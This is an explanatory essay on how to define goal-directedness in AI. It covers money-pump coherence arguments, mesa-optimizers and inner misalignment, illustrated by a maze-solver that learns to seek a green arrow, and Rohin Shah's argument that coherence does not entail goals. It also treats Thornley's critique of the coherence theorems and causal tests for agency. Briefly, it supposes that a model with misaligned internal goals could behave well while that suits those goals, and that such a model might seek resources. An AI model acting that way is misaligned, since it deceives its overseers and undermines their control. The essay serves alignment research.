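# Defining goal-directedness: Rohin Shah's coherence argument, formal tests for agency, and claims of inner misalignment

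## What "internal objective" and "inner misalignment" mean

Goal-directedness is the property of acting so as to bring about particular outcomes. A person looking for lost keys has it and a stone rolling downhill doesn't, but many cases fall in between, and there is no agreed definition for classifying them. The question matters in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might do harm and how to prevent it. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than by writing in a goal directly, so a system may learn to competently pursue something they never intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, calls a model "misaligned" when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Applying that definition requires identifying a model's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write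 in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the field has no established method for doing so reliably.

Suppose developers train a neural network to get out of mazes. Its input is an overhead view of the maze, and it moves one square at a time and earns a point for reaching the exit. Training adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds to its input) until it gets out quickly every time. A green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, but nobody notices this. Later, someone tries a maze with the arrow in one corner and an unmarked exit in another, and the network goes straight to the arrow and stays there. Most people would readily say that it wants the arrow, but they could mean quite different things by that.

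### Utility and the money pump

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick an action based on what it has observed so far. The maze-solver's policy takes an image of the maze and outputs a probability for each of up, down, left and right. The policy completely describes the system's behavior without reference to a goal.

Goals usually enter through a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, higher for those preferred. Where an option X could lead to several outcomes o, its expected utility weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

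EU(X) = Σ P(o | X) · u(o)

An agent maximises expected utility if it always takes an option with the highest total utility, weighted by probability. Suppose leaving a maze quickly is worth 10, leaving it slowly 6 and never leaving 0. A short corridor with a trapdoor that ends half of all attempts scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A long, safe corridor scores 6, so the agent takes the long one. Doubling every utility would not change any of its choices.

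The usual reason given for expecting a capable machine to fit this scheme is a coherence argument, and the simplest one is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to trade for a fruit it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with an apple again, but three cents poorer. No utility function fits its preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple.

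An obvious reply is that the agent should see this coming. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, grants the point. If the agent knows all three offers in advance, it can work out that it would accept the last one, so that taking the banana really means ending with an apple and less money. It prefers the cherry to that, so it stops at the cherry, one cent down and with a fruit it likes better. But Gustafsson also builds a pump that works on agents with foresight. In fruit, it runs like this:

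1. The trader offers to let the agent keep its apple for a cent and end the session.
2. If the agent declines, the trader offers a free banana and ends the session.
3. If the agent declines again, it chooses between a free cherry and the apple it already holds.

Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would take the cherry at the last step. The second step is therefore a choice between a banana and a cherry, and it would take the banana. So the first step is a choice between a banana and an apple for one cent, and it pays the cent. If it had declined everything, it would have ended up with the apple for free.

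Such an agent follows what Elliott Thornley calls a dominated strategy in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), meaning that some other strategy does better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. According to the general coherence argument, any agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility will follow a dominated strategy, and sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies, so they will look like expected utility maximisers. Thornley denies that any theorem supports the first premise, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputes the further step from coherence to goals. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), points out that the argument covers only things that have preferences which their own choices might thwart.

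Even as its defenders describe it, the coherence argument is about outward behavior. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. An observer can describe the administrator's choices as if they put a consistent price on a life, even if the administrator has never thought of one. A utility function inferred from choices describes those choices, whereas an internal objective is supposed to be part of the machinery that produces them.

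### Mesa-optimizers

The vocabulary for that machinery comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes training as a search, in which an algorithm (the base optimizer) looks for settings of a network's parameters that score well by some measure of success (the base objective). The resulting network may be only a collection of useful rules, or it may itself be an optimizer, which the paper defines as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta". The objective it searches with is the mesa-objective, or internal objective.

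The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers intend. The inner alignment problem is to make the internal objective match the base objective, and inner misalignment is a failure to do so. In the maze, the base objective gives a point for reaching the exit. If the network contains a planner that rates routes by whether they end at a green arrow, its internal objective is to reach the arrow. The two objectives agree on every maze the developers used, so pursuing either one would have earned the same reward in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment. In their example, every door in training is red, and the agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things.

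"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its internal structure, not by what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. It does have what the paper calls a behavioural objective, as does a brick, because this is just the objective an ideal observer would infer from behaviour alone. For a bottle cap, that objective may only be to behave like a bottle cap, which is accurate but not a useful description.

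Calling the maze-solver inner-misaligned in the 2019 sense therefore means claiming that it searches using an explicitly represented objective and that this objective differs from reaching the exit. If the network does no searching, it isn't inner-misaligned in this sense, however often it runs to the arrow. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, and that nobody had a formal specification of optimization to check a network against.

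Later writers have mostly loosened the term. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led from Peking University, describes the inner alignment problem as how to make a model pursue the intended objective, even given a perfect reward function, when it might have learned a proxy that correlated with that objective in training. The survey says that the problem shows up as goal misgeneralization, meaning competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations, and it treats mesa-optimization separately. The maze-solver fits this description whether or not it uses search. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) records an even broader use, in which inner misalignment is any difference between the ideal solution and the one that training produces. In this sense, a maze-solver that bumps into walls would also be inner misaligned. Real training practically never reaches the ideal, so calling a model inner misaligned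 in this sense is almost always true and conveys very little. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, still uses the 2019 sense and explains inner alignment in terms of mesa-optimizers.

### Three readings of "it wants the arrow"

On the **behavioural reading**, the sentence means that the goal predicts what the system does. This reading comes from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly in light of them. Someone who knows nothing about the network's parameters can predict where the maze-solver will be in twenty moves by assuming that it is trying to reach the arrow and can see the walls. On Dennett's view, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains it, describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires must explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or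 an artefact would. The rolling stone doesn't meet this condition, because gravity already explains its motion.

Philosophers disagree about how much a successful prediction of this sort shows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the intentional stance as a practical strategy that requires no commitment about what a system really is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the stance's usefulness as good evidence that a system really is an intentional agent.

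The **causal reading** of the sentence is that the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. The paper turns this contrast into one of several formal definitions of agency.

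In the maze, the test might be to rewire the controls so that "left" moves the system right. A system that wants the arrow in the causal sense will change its moves once it has had a chance to learn about the rewiring. A frozen policy, whose parameters no longer change, will generally carry on as before. Kenton and colleagues accept that, on their definition, the learned policy is usually not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. Training adapts the policy to whatever earns reward, so if the developers trained again with the arrow and the exit in different places, the new policy would head for the exit. Oddly, then, the maze-solver taken together with its training seems to have been after the exit all along.

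On the **mechanistic reading**, the sentence means that the system contains a representation of the arrow and uses it to choose actions. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a policy plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state of the world, another predicts how an action will change that state, and the last predicts the reward in a given state. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward and refines its plan towards the sequences that score highest. If the maze-solver worked this way, one could check whether the part that predicts reward gives high scores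 to squares with green arrows.

Training could instead have produced a network that steps towards the nearest patch of green and predicts nothing. The wiki entry *Goal-Directedness* on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, calls such cases implicit goal-directedness, meaning that the policy drives the world towards a certain state without explicitly representing it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction between "clean" goal-directedness, where the goal is separable from the machinery that pursues it, and "messy" goal-directedness, which emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, with humans probably somewhere in between.

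Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate text-based grid mazes. They trained probes, which are small classifiers used to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information. These results are suggestive, but probes show only that the information is present, and the mechanistic reading also requires that the model use it.

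The same experiments also produced a weaker version of the green arrow behaviour. One set of mazes contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. This behaviour alone does not show whether the model had a weak goal of getting the key or was distracted by it.

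### What each reading rules out

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "The maze-solver wants to do whatever it does" is not falsifiable because it fits any behaviour, and the bottle cap's behavioural objective has the same problem.

On the behavioural reading, "it wants the arrow" implies that the maze-solver will not head for the bare exit when the arrow is elsewhere. Only some mazes can test this. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good and seeking looks the same as wandering. They also raise a problem of granularity, since a mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the maze-solver might be after green arrows, arrows of any colour or anything green, and a single test with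 a green arrow in the corner cannot distinguish these goals. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, which seems too strong for this case. Their examples show that a tester has to name the rival goals and build mazes where those goals lead to different moves, which is easy to do for the arrow and the exit.

On the causal reading, by contrast, the system's moves must change if their effects change and it has had the opportunity to learn of the change. No number of successful predictions in ordinary mazes can establish this, because the predictions would also succeed if the system were following a fixed habit.

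The mechanistic reading is compatible with either result in the corner test. It is false if nothing in the network represents the arrow, or if investigators can alter that representation without ever affecting the choice of route. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned internal goals could still behave well when doing so is useful to those goals. A maze-solver that walks to the bare exit therefore refutes the behavioural claim but not the mechanistic one. The simple green-follower, by contrast, confirms the behavioural claim in maze after maze. It counts as inner-misaligned in the loose sense of the 2025 survey but not by the 2019 definition, and running it through more mazes would not make it meet that definition.

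## Shah's argument that coherence does not imply goals

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) is a short post in a series on whether advanced AI must have goals. It criticises an argument that Shah used to hear often. According to that argument, people will not be able to spot failures of coherence in a superintelligent system, because the system could spot them too and fix them. People should therefore model the system as maximising expected utility, and since expected utility maximisers are dangerous, so is the system.

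Shah grants everything up to the word "dangerous". The familiar stories about dangerous maximisers, in which a machine guards its utility function against tampering or causes a catastrophe because the function is slightly wrong, are stories about machines that have goals or that explicitly maximise a reward. Coherence does not supply the goal:

1. Whatever a system does, its behaviour maximises some utility function.
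2. Some behaviour is not goal-directed.
3. So nobody can conclude that a system is goal-directed just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

The proof of step 1 takes one line. Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the system has observed and done, and let a be its next action. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

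Suppose a robot can twitch, stand still or roll to its charger, and it always twitches. For every history, the utility function U gives 1 to twitching and 0 to the other two actions. Over ten steps the robot scores ten, the highest possible total, so it perfectly maximises U. The same construction works for any policy, because it copies the policy into the utility function.

The construction needs a small change if the robot's battery can run out. Suppose the battery lasts ten steps. A robot that always twitches would collect ten points, but one that twitched nine times, charged at step ten and then twitched ten more times would collect 19, so always twitching would no longer be the best policy. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction suggested giving no points from the first departure onwards, which leaves the robot that charges with only nine. Shah replied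 that the post had assumed a robot that runs forever, for which either version works.

Another commenter worried that a twitching robot might seize resources so that it could go on twitching, but this robot isn't trying to twitch as much as possible. Shah took up a suggestion from the commenter Gurkenglas to picture a random number generator wired to some motors. If the machine breaks down, the utility function it "maximised" must have assigned the highest value to breaking down at that moment. An observer writes the function afterwards, and it has no effect on the motors.

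Shah's examples for step 2 are the twitching robot, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a fixed table of randomly generated actions. None of them seems to have a goal, and nobody can exploit them, since they don't seem to want anything that a trader could take away. Shah answers the possible objection that such agents are too stupid to matter by arguing that one could contain a model of the world good enough to predict the future and work out how to change it, without the model ever affecting its actions.

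Step 2 relies on intuition. In a companion post two days earlier, Shah suggested that an agent is goal-directed if people can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some particular goal. "Human well-being" should count as a goal and "follow this particular policy" should not, but Shah admitted not knowing how to draw the line in theory. The argument still works, because it needs only one clear case of behaviour without a goal, and the twitching robot is a very clear one.

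### Why the construction needs whole histories

The agent that traded its apple in a circle and lost three cents looks foolish if only its final holdings matter. But if outcomes are whole histories, it may have wanted exactly that series of trades. Grace (2021) gives an everyday example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An airline does not money-pump a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because the traveller wanted to spend time in Paris.

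The result is different if utility depends only on the final state of the world, as in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Suppose each twitch flips the robot's arm between up and down. After nine twitches, a robot that started with its arm up has it down, and a robot that started with it down has it up. Either could have finished in the other position by standing still once. Explaining the first case requires "down" to be worth at least as much as "up", and explaining the second requires the reverse, so the two must be worth the same. A utility function over final states can therefore describe the twitching robot only as indifferent to where its arm ends up. U(h, a) is not limited in this way, because the two cases involve different histories.

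Shah argues against insisting that preferences be over states of the world, because snapshots of the world can't capture everything people care about and nobody has shown that an AI system must have preferences over them. There may well be reasons to expect such preferences, for instance that people will want systems that achieve results. But then those reasons lead to goal-directedness, and the coherence theorems only describe what follows.

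One critic objected that this understates what the theorems can predict. An *E. coli* bacterium searching for food has to use limited resources efficiently, and once an observer has decided what counts as a resource, coherence yields testable predictions about how the bacterium swims. Shah agreed, and said that the extra assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system. In his post, he was criticizing people who conclude that a system is dangerous because it is intelligent, without making any such assumptions.

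### What Shah left open

Shah accepts that nobody would deliberately build a superintelligent twitcher, and the post does not claim that advanced AI will lack goals. Shah also expects that a system maximising an *explicitly represented* utility function would usually behave as if it had a goal, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to produce goal-driven behaviour. Such a system is close to what Hubinger and colleagues later called a mesa-optimizer. The copied function U(h, a) is generally far from simple, because it is as complicated as the policy itself.

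In a follow-up post in January 2019, Shah considered whether people would build goal-directed systems anyway, and concluded that by default they probably would. One reason was that people want help with their goals. Another was that goal-directed search is one of the few known ways for a machine to outperform its makers, as when AlphaGo found a Go move that no human expert expected. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, also explicitly aim to build goal-directed agents, although Shah thought that the agents of the time mostly repeated whatever had worked before. Shah was less impressed by the argument that all known intelligent beings have goals, since humans are close to a sample of one.

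In a later comment, Shah wrote that deep reinforcement learning now looked more likely to produce powerful AI than it had in 2018, and that it would probably, though not certainly, produce strongly goal-directed systems. This doesn't affect the original argument that coherence does not imply goals, because it is evidence about how people build AI.

### Did anyone hold the view Shah attacked?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a review of the post that the theorems do not imply goal-directed behaviour, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed they did. Kosoy read him as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, then it must be an expected utility maximiser. Shah replied that readers come away from Yudkowsky's writing believing the stronger claim, whether or not he made it, and that he wrote the post to correct that belief.

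Kosoy agrees with Shah about the theorems themselves, and accepts that calling a goal-directed agent an expected utility maximiser conveys very little information without further constraints. But Kosoy takes this as a sign that the theorems start from the wrong assumptions for studying goals, and that researchers should look for better ones.

Kosoy and Shah disagree about what follows for AI design. Kosoy read Shah as wanting to do without goal-directed AI and doubted that this was wise, because defending the world against a misaligned AI would probably take the long-term planning of a powerful goal-directed system. Shah replied that this was no longer the case, if it ever had been, but still didn't think strong goal-directedness was necessary. Shah's example was Google Maps, which plans routes without trying to gain resources for itself. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works only within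 a model that its makers supplied, whereas a reliable defence would need an AI that builds its own model of the world.

### Are the odd policies too big to build?

The commenter who repaired the utility function also made a more ambitious objection, that any real policy has to be compressed and compression may favour goals. A policy with an arbitrary action for every possible history amounts to a lookup table too large to build. If the system makes one yes-or-no observation per step, then after 300 steps there are 2^300 possible sequences, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

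A size limit rules out most policies, including the random table, at least over long histories. But many small policies have no goals. As Shah pointed out, the limit doesn't exclude the twitching robot, and the agent that picks actions starting with "A" also fits in a few lines of code.

Ronny Fernandez (2019) makes better use of simplicity in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. On this account, a system has a goal if "it maximises this utility function" is the best available explanation of its behaviour. The twitching robot doesn't qualify, because "it twitches" is shorter and predicts its behaviour just as well. *Agents and Devices* had already turned a similar comparison into a formal test that excludes contrived utility functions.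 Shah liked Fernandez's idea as an account of what people mean by a goal, but not as an argument about risk. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it has a goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace also objected that Shah's argument concerns logical implication, while anyone worried about AI wants to know what is likely. Coherence could make some behaviours much more common without ruling any out.

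Her case depends on looking inside the system. She imagines an Assistant-Bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer can excuse this by supposing that the bot likes that exact sequence of purchases. But if it has three separate preferences, for the user to have a membership, to have a better one and to have money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this, it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. Competition from less wasteful systems might also pressure it to change.

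Grace also argues that such a change would probably make the bot more goal-directed. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of exactly twelve than to start caring about one particular sequence of red and blue. It ends up much as it was, but with less waste. She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. The pressure may not apply at all to a creature that has nothing like preferences.

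In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah replied that she had assumed goal-directedness from the start, because a system has to care about something before incoherence can leave it worse off. Grace then distinguished between weakly having goals, where outcomes have some influence on decisions, and strongly having them, where the system pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence might push a system from weakly to strongly having goals. Shah agreed that this argument makes sense but saw a gap one step earlier, between being intelligent and weakly having goals. Shah thought it was at best questionable whether the language model GPT-3 cared about things. Rob Bensinger suggested that the word "imply" in Shah's original title was causing some of the confusion, since in ordinary speech it can mean "make likely". He proposed "entail", which is now in the title.

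Richard Ngo's objection in the same thread is harder to answer. He argues that Grace needs preferences that exist inside the system, separate from its behaviour, but describes them only as tendencies to produce certain outcomes. Ngo compares expected utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. People could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of too much damage, but it doesn't follow that a real person has a number of health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that doctors should triage patients using such a number would be a great advance, even if "damage" remained undefined. Ngo accepted that it might help with triage, but wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver with it.

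Grace's essay gives a partial answer. In her example, one couple sits in a parked car because they are happy there, and another because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically, but the difference between the couples will eventually show. The example makes it plausible that internal preferences exist, but it gives no method for finding them in a neural network, whose parts are not separate in the way two people are.

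### Does training on outcomes remove the odd preferences?

A more recent comment under Shah's post defends the coherence argument by appealing to how systems are trained. Reinforcement learning usually grades later outcomes, so a policy that trades fruit in circles, or wastes energy running in circles, gets lower grades. On this view, it doesn't matter that some utility function over histories assigns high value to circular trades, because training would eliminate a system with those preferences.

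The reply split the case for danger into two parts. The first is a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is the claim that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will pursue dangerous intermediate aims, such as gaining resources. Training on outcomes is a good candidate for the first part, and developers increasingly train language models this way by rewarding answers that a program can check. But this is a fact about training, and Shah's point was that the argument needs some such fact.

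The reply seems right, and the appeal to training is also weaker than it first appears. Grading by outcomes removes only policies that fail to produce the outcome during training. The maze-solver's developers graded outcomes, and it still learned to follow the arrow. A network that solved every training maze but twitched in any unfamiliar one would also have received a perfect score. Shah and others returned to this problem in a 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization.

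### Thornley's attack on the theorems

Shah accepts that a superintelligent system will look like an expected utility maximiser, but argues that this does not imply that the system has goals. Thornley denies that anyone has proven the claim Shah accepts.

The theorem people cite most often is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Shah describes it as a way of writing down choices compactly. With 100 possible outcomes, a full list of which outcome the agent picks from each pair has 4,950 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 100 outcomes is enough. Once the agent can also choose between gambles, there are infinitely many options, but under certain conditions 100 numbers are still enough. Those numbers are the utility function, and they can take any values.

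Thornley's objection concerns the theorem's conditions. The theorem applies to an agent if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and dominated strategies appear nowhere in it. Showing that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must satisfy the axioms requires a money pump for each axiom, and Thornley thinks the pump for completeness fails. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap rather than indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the extra dollar to the album.

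Such a person might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But their preferences don't force them to make the second swap. They can follow the rule of never taking anything worse than an option they already turned down. Having turned down the egg with the dollar, they refuse the egg without it and keep the album. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, and that an agent who knows what offers are coming never has to act against its preferences to follow it. One critic replied that real agents rarely know this. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't help the coherence argument either.

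A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title "just straightforwardly wrong", since the theorems are real and do concern a kind of coherence. The commenter also found completeness quite a reasonable assumption. The complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't show that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

Thornley's claim that an agent with a preferential gap cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser is compatible with Shah's claim that everything can, because Thornley is describing the agent's preferences rather than its behaviour. The person with the egg and the album has a policy, and U(h, a) fits that policy as well as it fits any other. But no utility function matches their *preferences*, including the gap. The distinction applies to a neural network only if it has preferences apart from what it does.

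### Five tests for a definition

If utility functions in general are too permissive, a definition of goal-directedness needs something stricter. Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman searched the literature for it and published a review on LessWrong in January 2021. They identified five properties that writers on the subject expect goal-directedness to have, and offered them as tests for any proposed definition. They did not claim that all five are fundamental.

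Shah's argument implies that a definition of goal-directedness must not count every utility function as a goal. The definition might allow only simple utility functions, or it might drop them and describe goals in terms of the system's own concepts. Ngo prefers the second approach, but nobody yet knows how to extract those concepts reliably.

The next property is explainability, meaning that the more goal-directed a system is, the more an explanation in terms of goals should improve on a mechanical one. A goal-directed system should also generalise, changing its behaviour when its surroundings change so that it still pursues the goal. Psychologists use much the same test to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit, which is quick and takes little effort but is inflexible.

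The fourth property, far-sightedness, appears mainly in writing about AI safety, where the worrying scenarios involve plans that take a long time to achieve their aims. Outside that field, a system that looks only one step ahead can still count as goal-directed.

The last is efficiency. According to the review, a more goal-directed system should move towards its goal more directly, but it needn't be especially good at reaching it. A weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one does. Some minimum skill is necessary, though, because otherwise an observer couldn't tell what the player was trying to do.

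Shimi, Campolo and Collman then applied the tests to existing proposals. Dennett's intentional stance does well on explainability and generalisation, but barely addresses what can count as a goal. Its main weakness is that it isn't formal, since Dennett doesn't specify whether a "better" explanation is more accurate, takes less computation, or combines the two in some way.

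## Formal tests for whether a system is an agent

Dennett left open what makes one explanation of a system better than another. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the question into one of probability. They describe any system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs. As an agent, it picks the best actions for some goal, with occasional mistakes. An observer works out how probable the system's actions would be on average across many possible devices, does the same across many possible goals, and compares the two with Bayes' rule. If the odds start out even:

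P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

"Agents and Devices" applies its test to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and whatever is directly ahead, while an agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the odds are hundreds of millions to one that it is a device. When it goes straight to the magenta balloon, the odds are more than 900 to one that it is an agent. A triangle that takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counts as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident.

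Shah's copied utility function isn't a problem here, because the only possible goals are the four balloons. A more general version of the test allows every computable goal and every computable device, and gives less weight to those with long descriptions. But a device's program can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planner to the description. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

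Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, "it goes left" is already about as short as a description can get, so mentioning a goal can't shorten it. The method is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock that happens to fit a pipe as an agent.

### The mouse on the ice

The causal test in "Discovering Agents" is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

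The model has three object-level variables, which describe what happens in one round: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism is the mouse's decision rule for the choice, p for the position and q for getting the cheese.

The difference is clearest when the mouse plays many rounds. If an experimenter changes a mechanism, the change applies in every round, so the mouse has time to learn about it. Changing an object-level variable, for example by picking up the mouse and putting it on the left, affects a single round after the learning is over, when the mouse can no longer adapt.

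If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by landing on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left succeeds with probability 0.30. Moving the cheese or reversing the effect of the ice swaps these numbers, and doing both swaps them back:

| p (lands where it meant to) | q (cheese on the right) | Success going right | Success going left |
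|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese and learns that q has dropped to 0.1 will therefore start going left. The size of the change matters, because if p fell only from 0.75 to 0.6, going right would still be better, and even a perfectly rational mouse would not change direction.

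To find the causal arrows, the experimenter uses a leave-one-out search. The experimenter takes two variables, such as q and the mouse's rule, fixes all the others, and changes q. If the rule ever changes, there is an arrow from q to the rule. Fixing the other variables prevents an indirect effect from looking like a direct one. The experimenter repeats this for every pair of variables in both directions, which makes 30 searches for the mouse's six variables.

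The search finds the ordinary arrows from choice to position and from position to cheese, and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. It also finds arrows from p and q to the mouse's rule. These run opposite to the order of events, because p and q govern what happens after the choice, yet they affect how the mouse chooses.

This doesn't yet show whether the mouse cares about the cheese or its own position. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two using "terminal edges". An arrow from a variable's mechanism to the mouse's rule is terminal if the rule still responds to that mechanism when the variable no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything.

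The arrow from the cheese's location passes both checks. In the first, there is nothing to disconnect because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, and the mouse's rule still responds when the cheese moves. In the second, the experimenter disconnects the mouse's choice from its position, so that the mouse lands on either side regardless of what it chose. The mouse then has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves.

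The arrow from slipping fails because the mouse's position matters only as a way to get cheese. If the experimenter disconnects position from cheese, so that the mouse is equally likely to be fed wherever it stands, the mouse no longer has any reason to care how slippery the floor is.

A second algorithm then identifies the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, and a utility if one runs out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. Here the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is its utility, and its position is neither. Shah's twitching robot fails the test because it would keep twitching however anyone rewired its motors. The test doesn't use the utility function that fits the robot's behaviour.

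### What the theorem proves

Theorem 1 in "Discovering Agents" concerns systems that really do contain agents choosing actions to maximise utilities. It proves that the two algorithms correctly recover the decisions, the utilities and which agent they belong to, given five assumptions:

- Causal paths from decisions to utilities link everything that belongs to one agent into a single group, separate from every other agent's.
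- Every agent maximises expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter has done to the mechanisms.
- Agents break ties in a fixed way, so they never switch policies without a reason.
- Only decisions have terminal edges running into their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The theorem starts from agents that maximise expected utility and shows that experiments can find them, so it can't be used to argue that capable systems have goals. The assumption is also unrealistic for mice and neural networks, which don't always choose the best option.

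The algorithms can still find decisions under weaker conditions, but they may also label some other variables as decisions. The model has to include something the agent cares about enough to shape its policy. The experimenter also has to make a change that alters the best policy, in a way the agent can respond to. So a system that doesn't respond may not be an agent, or it may be an agent that hasn't noticed the change.

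### Hard cases

Many reinforcement learning systems combine a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, with an actor, which picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The algorithms identify two agents in such a system. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction. Neither has reward itself as its utility, although the system as a whole clearly seems to pursue reward.

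The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram of this system, with only the critic as an agent, leads to the wrong conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. The algorithms rule out that diagram. If the model leaves out the critic, the whole system appears as one agent that maximises reward. Kenton and colleagues described this simpler model as accurate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, proved that it is, at least when the system takes only one action. In that case, changes to the detailed model and the corresponding changes to the simpler model lead to the same outcomes.

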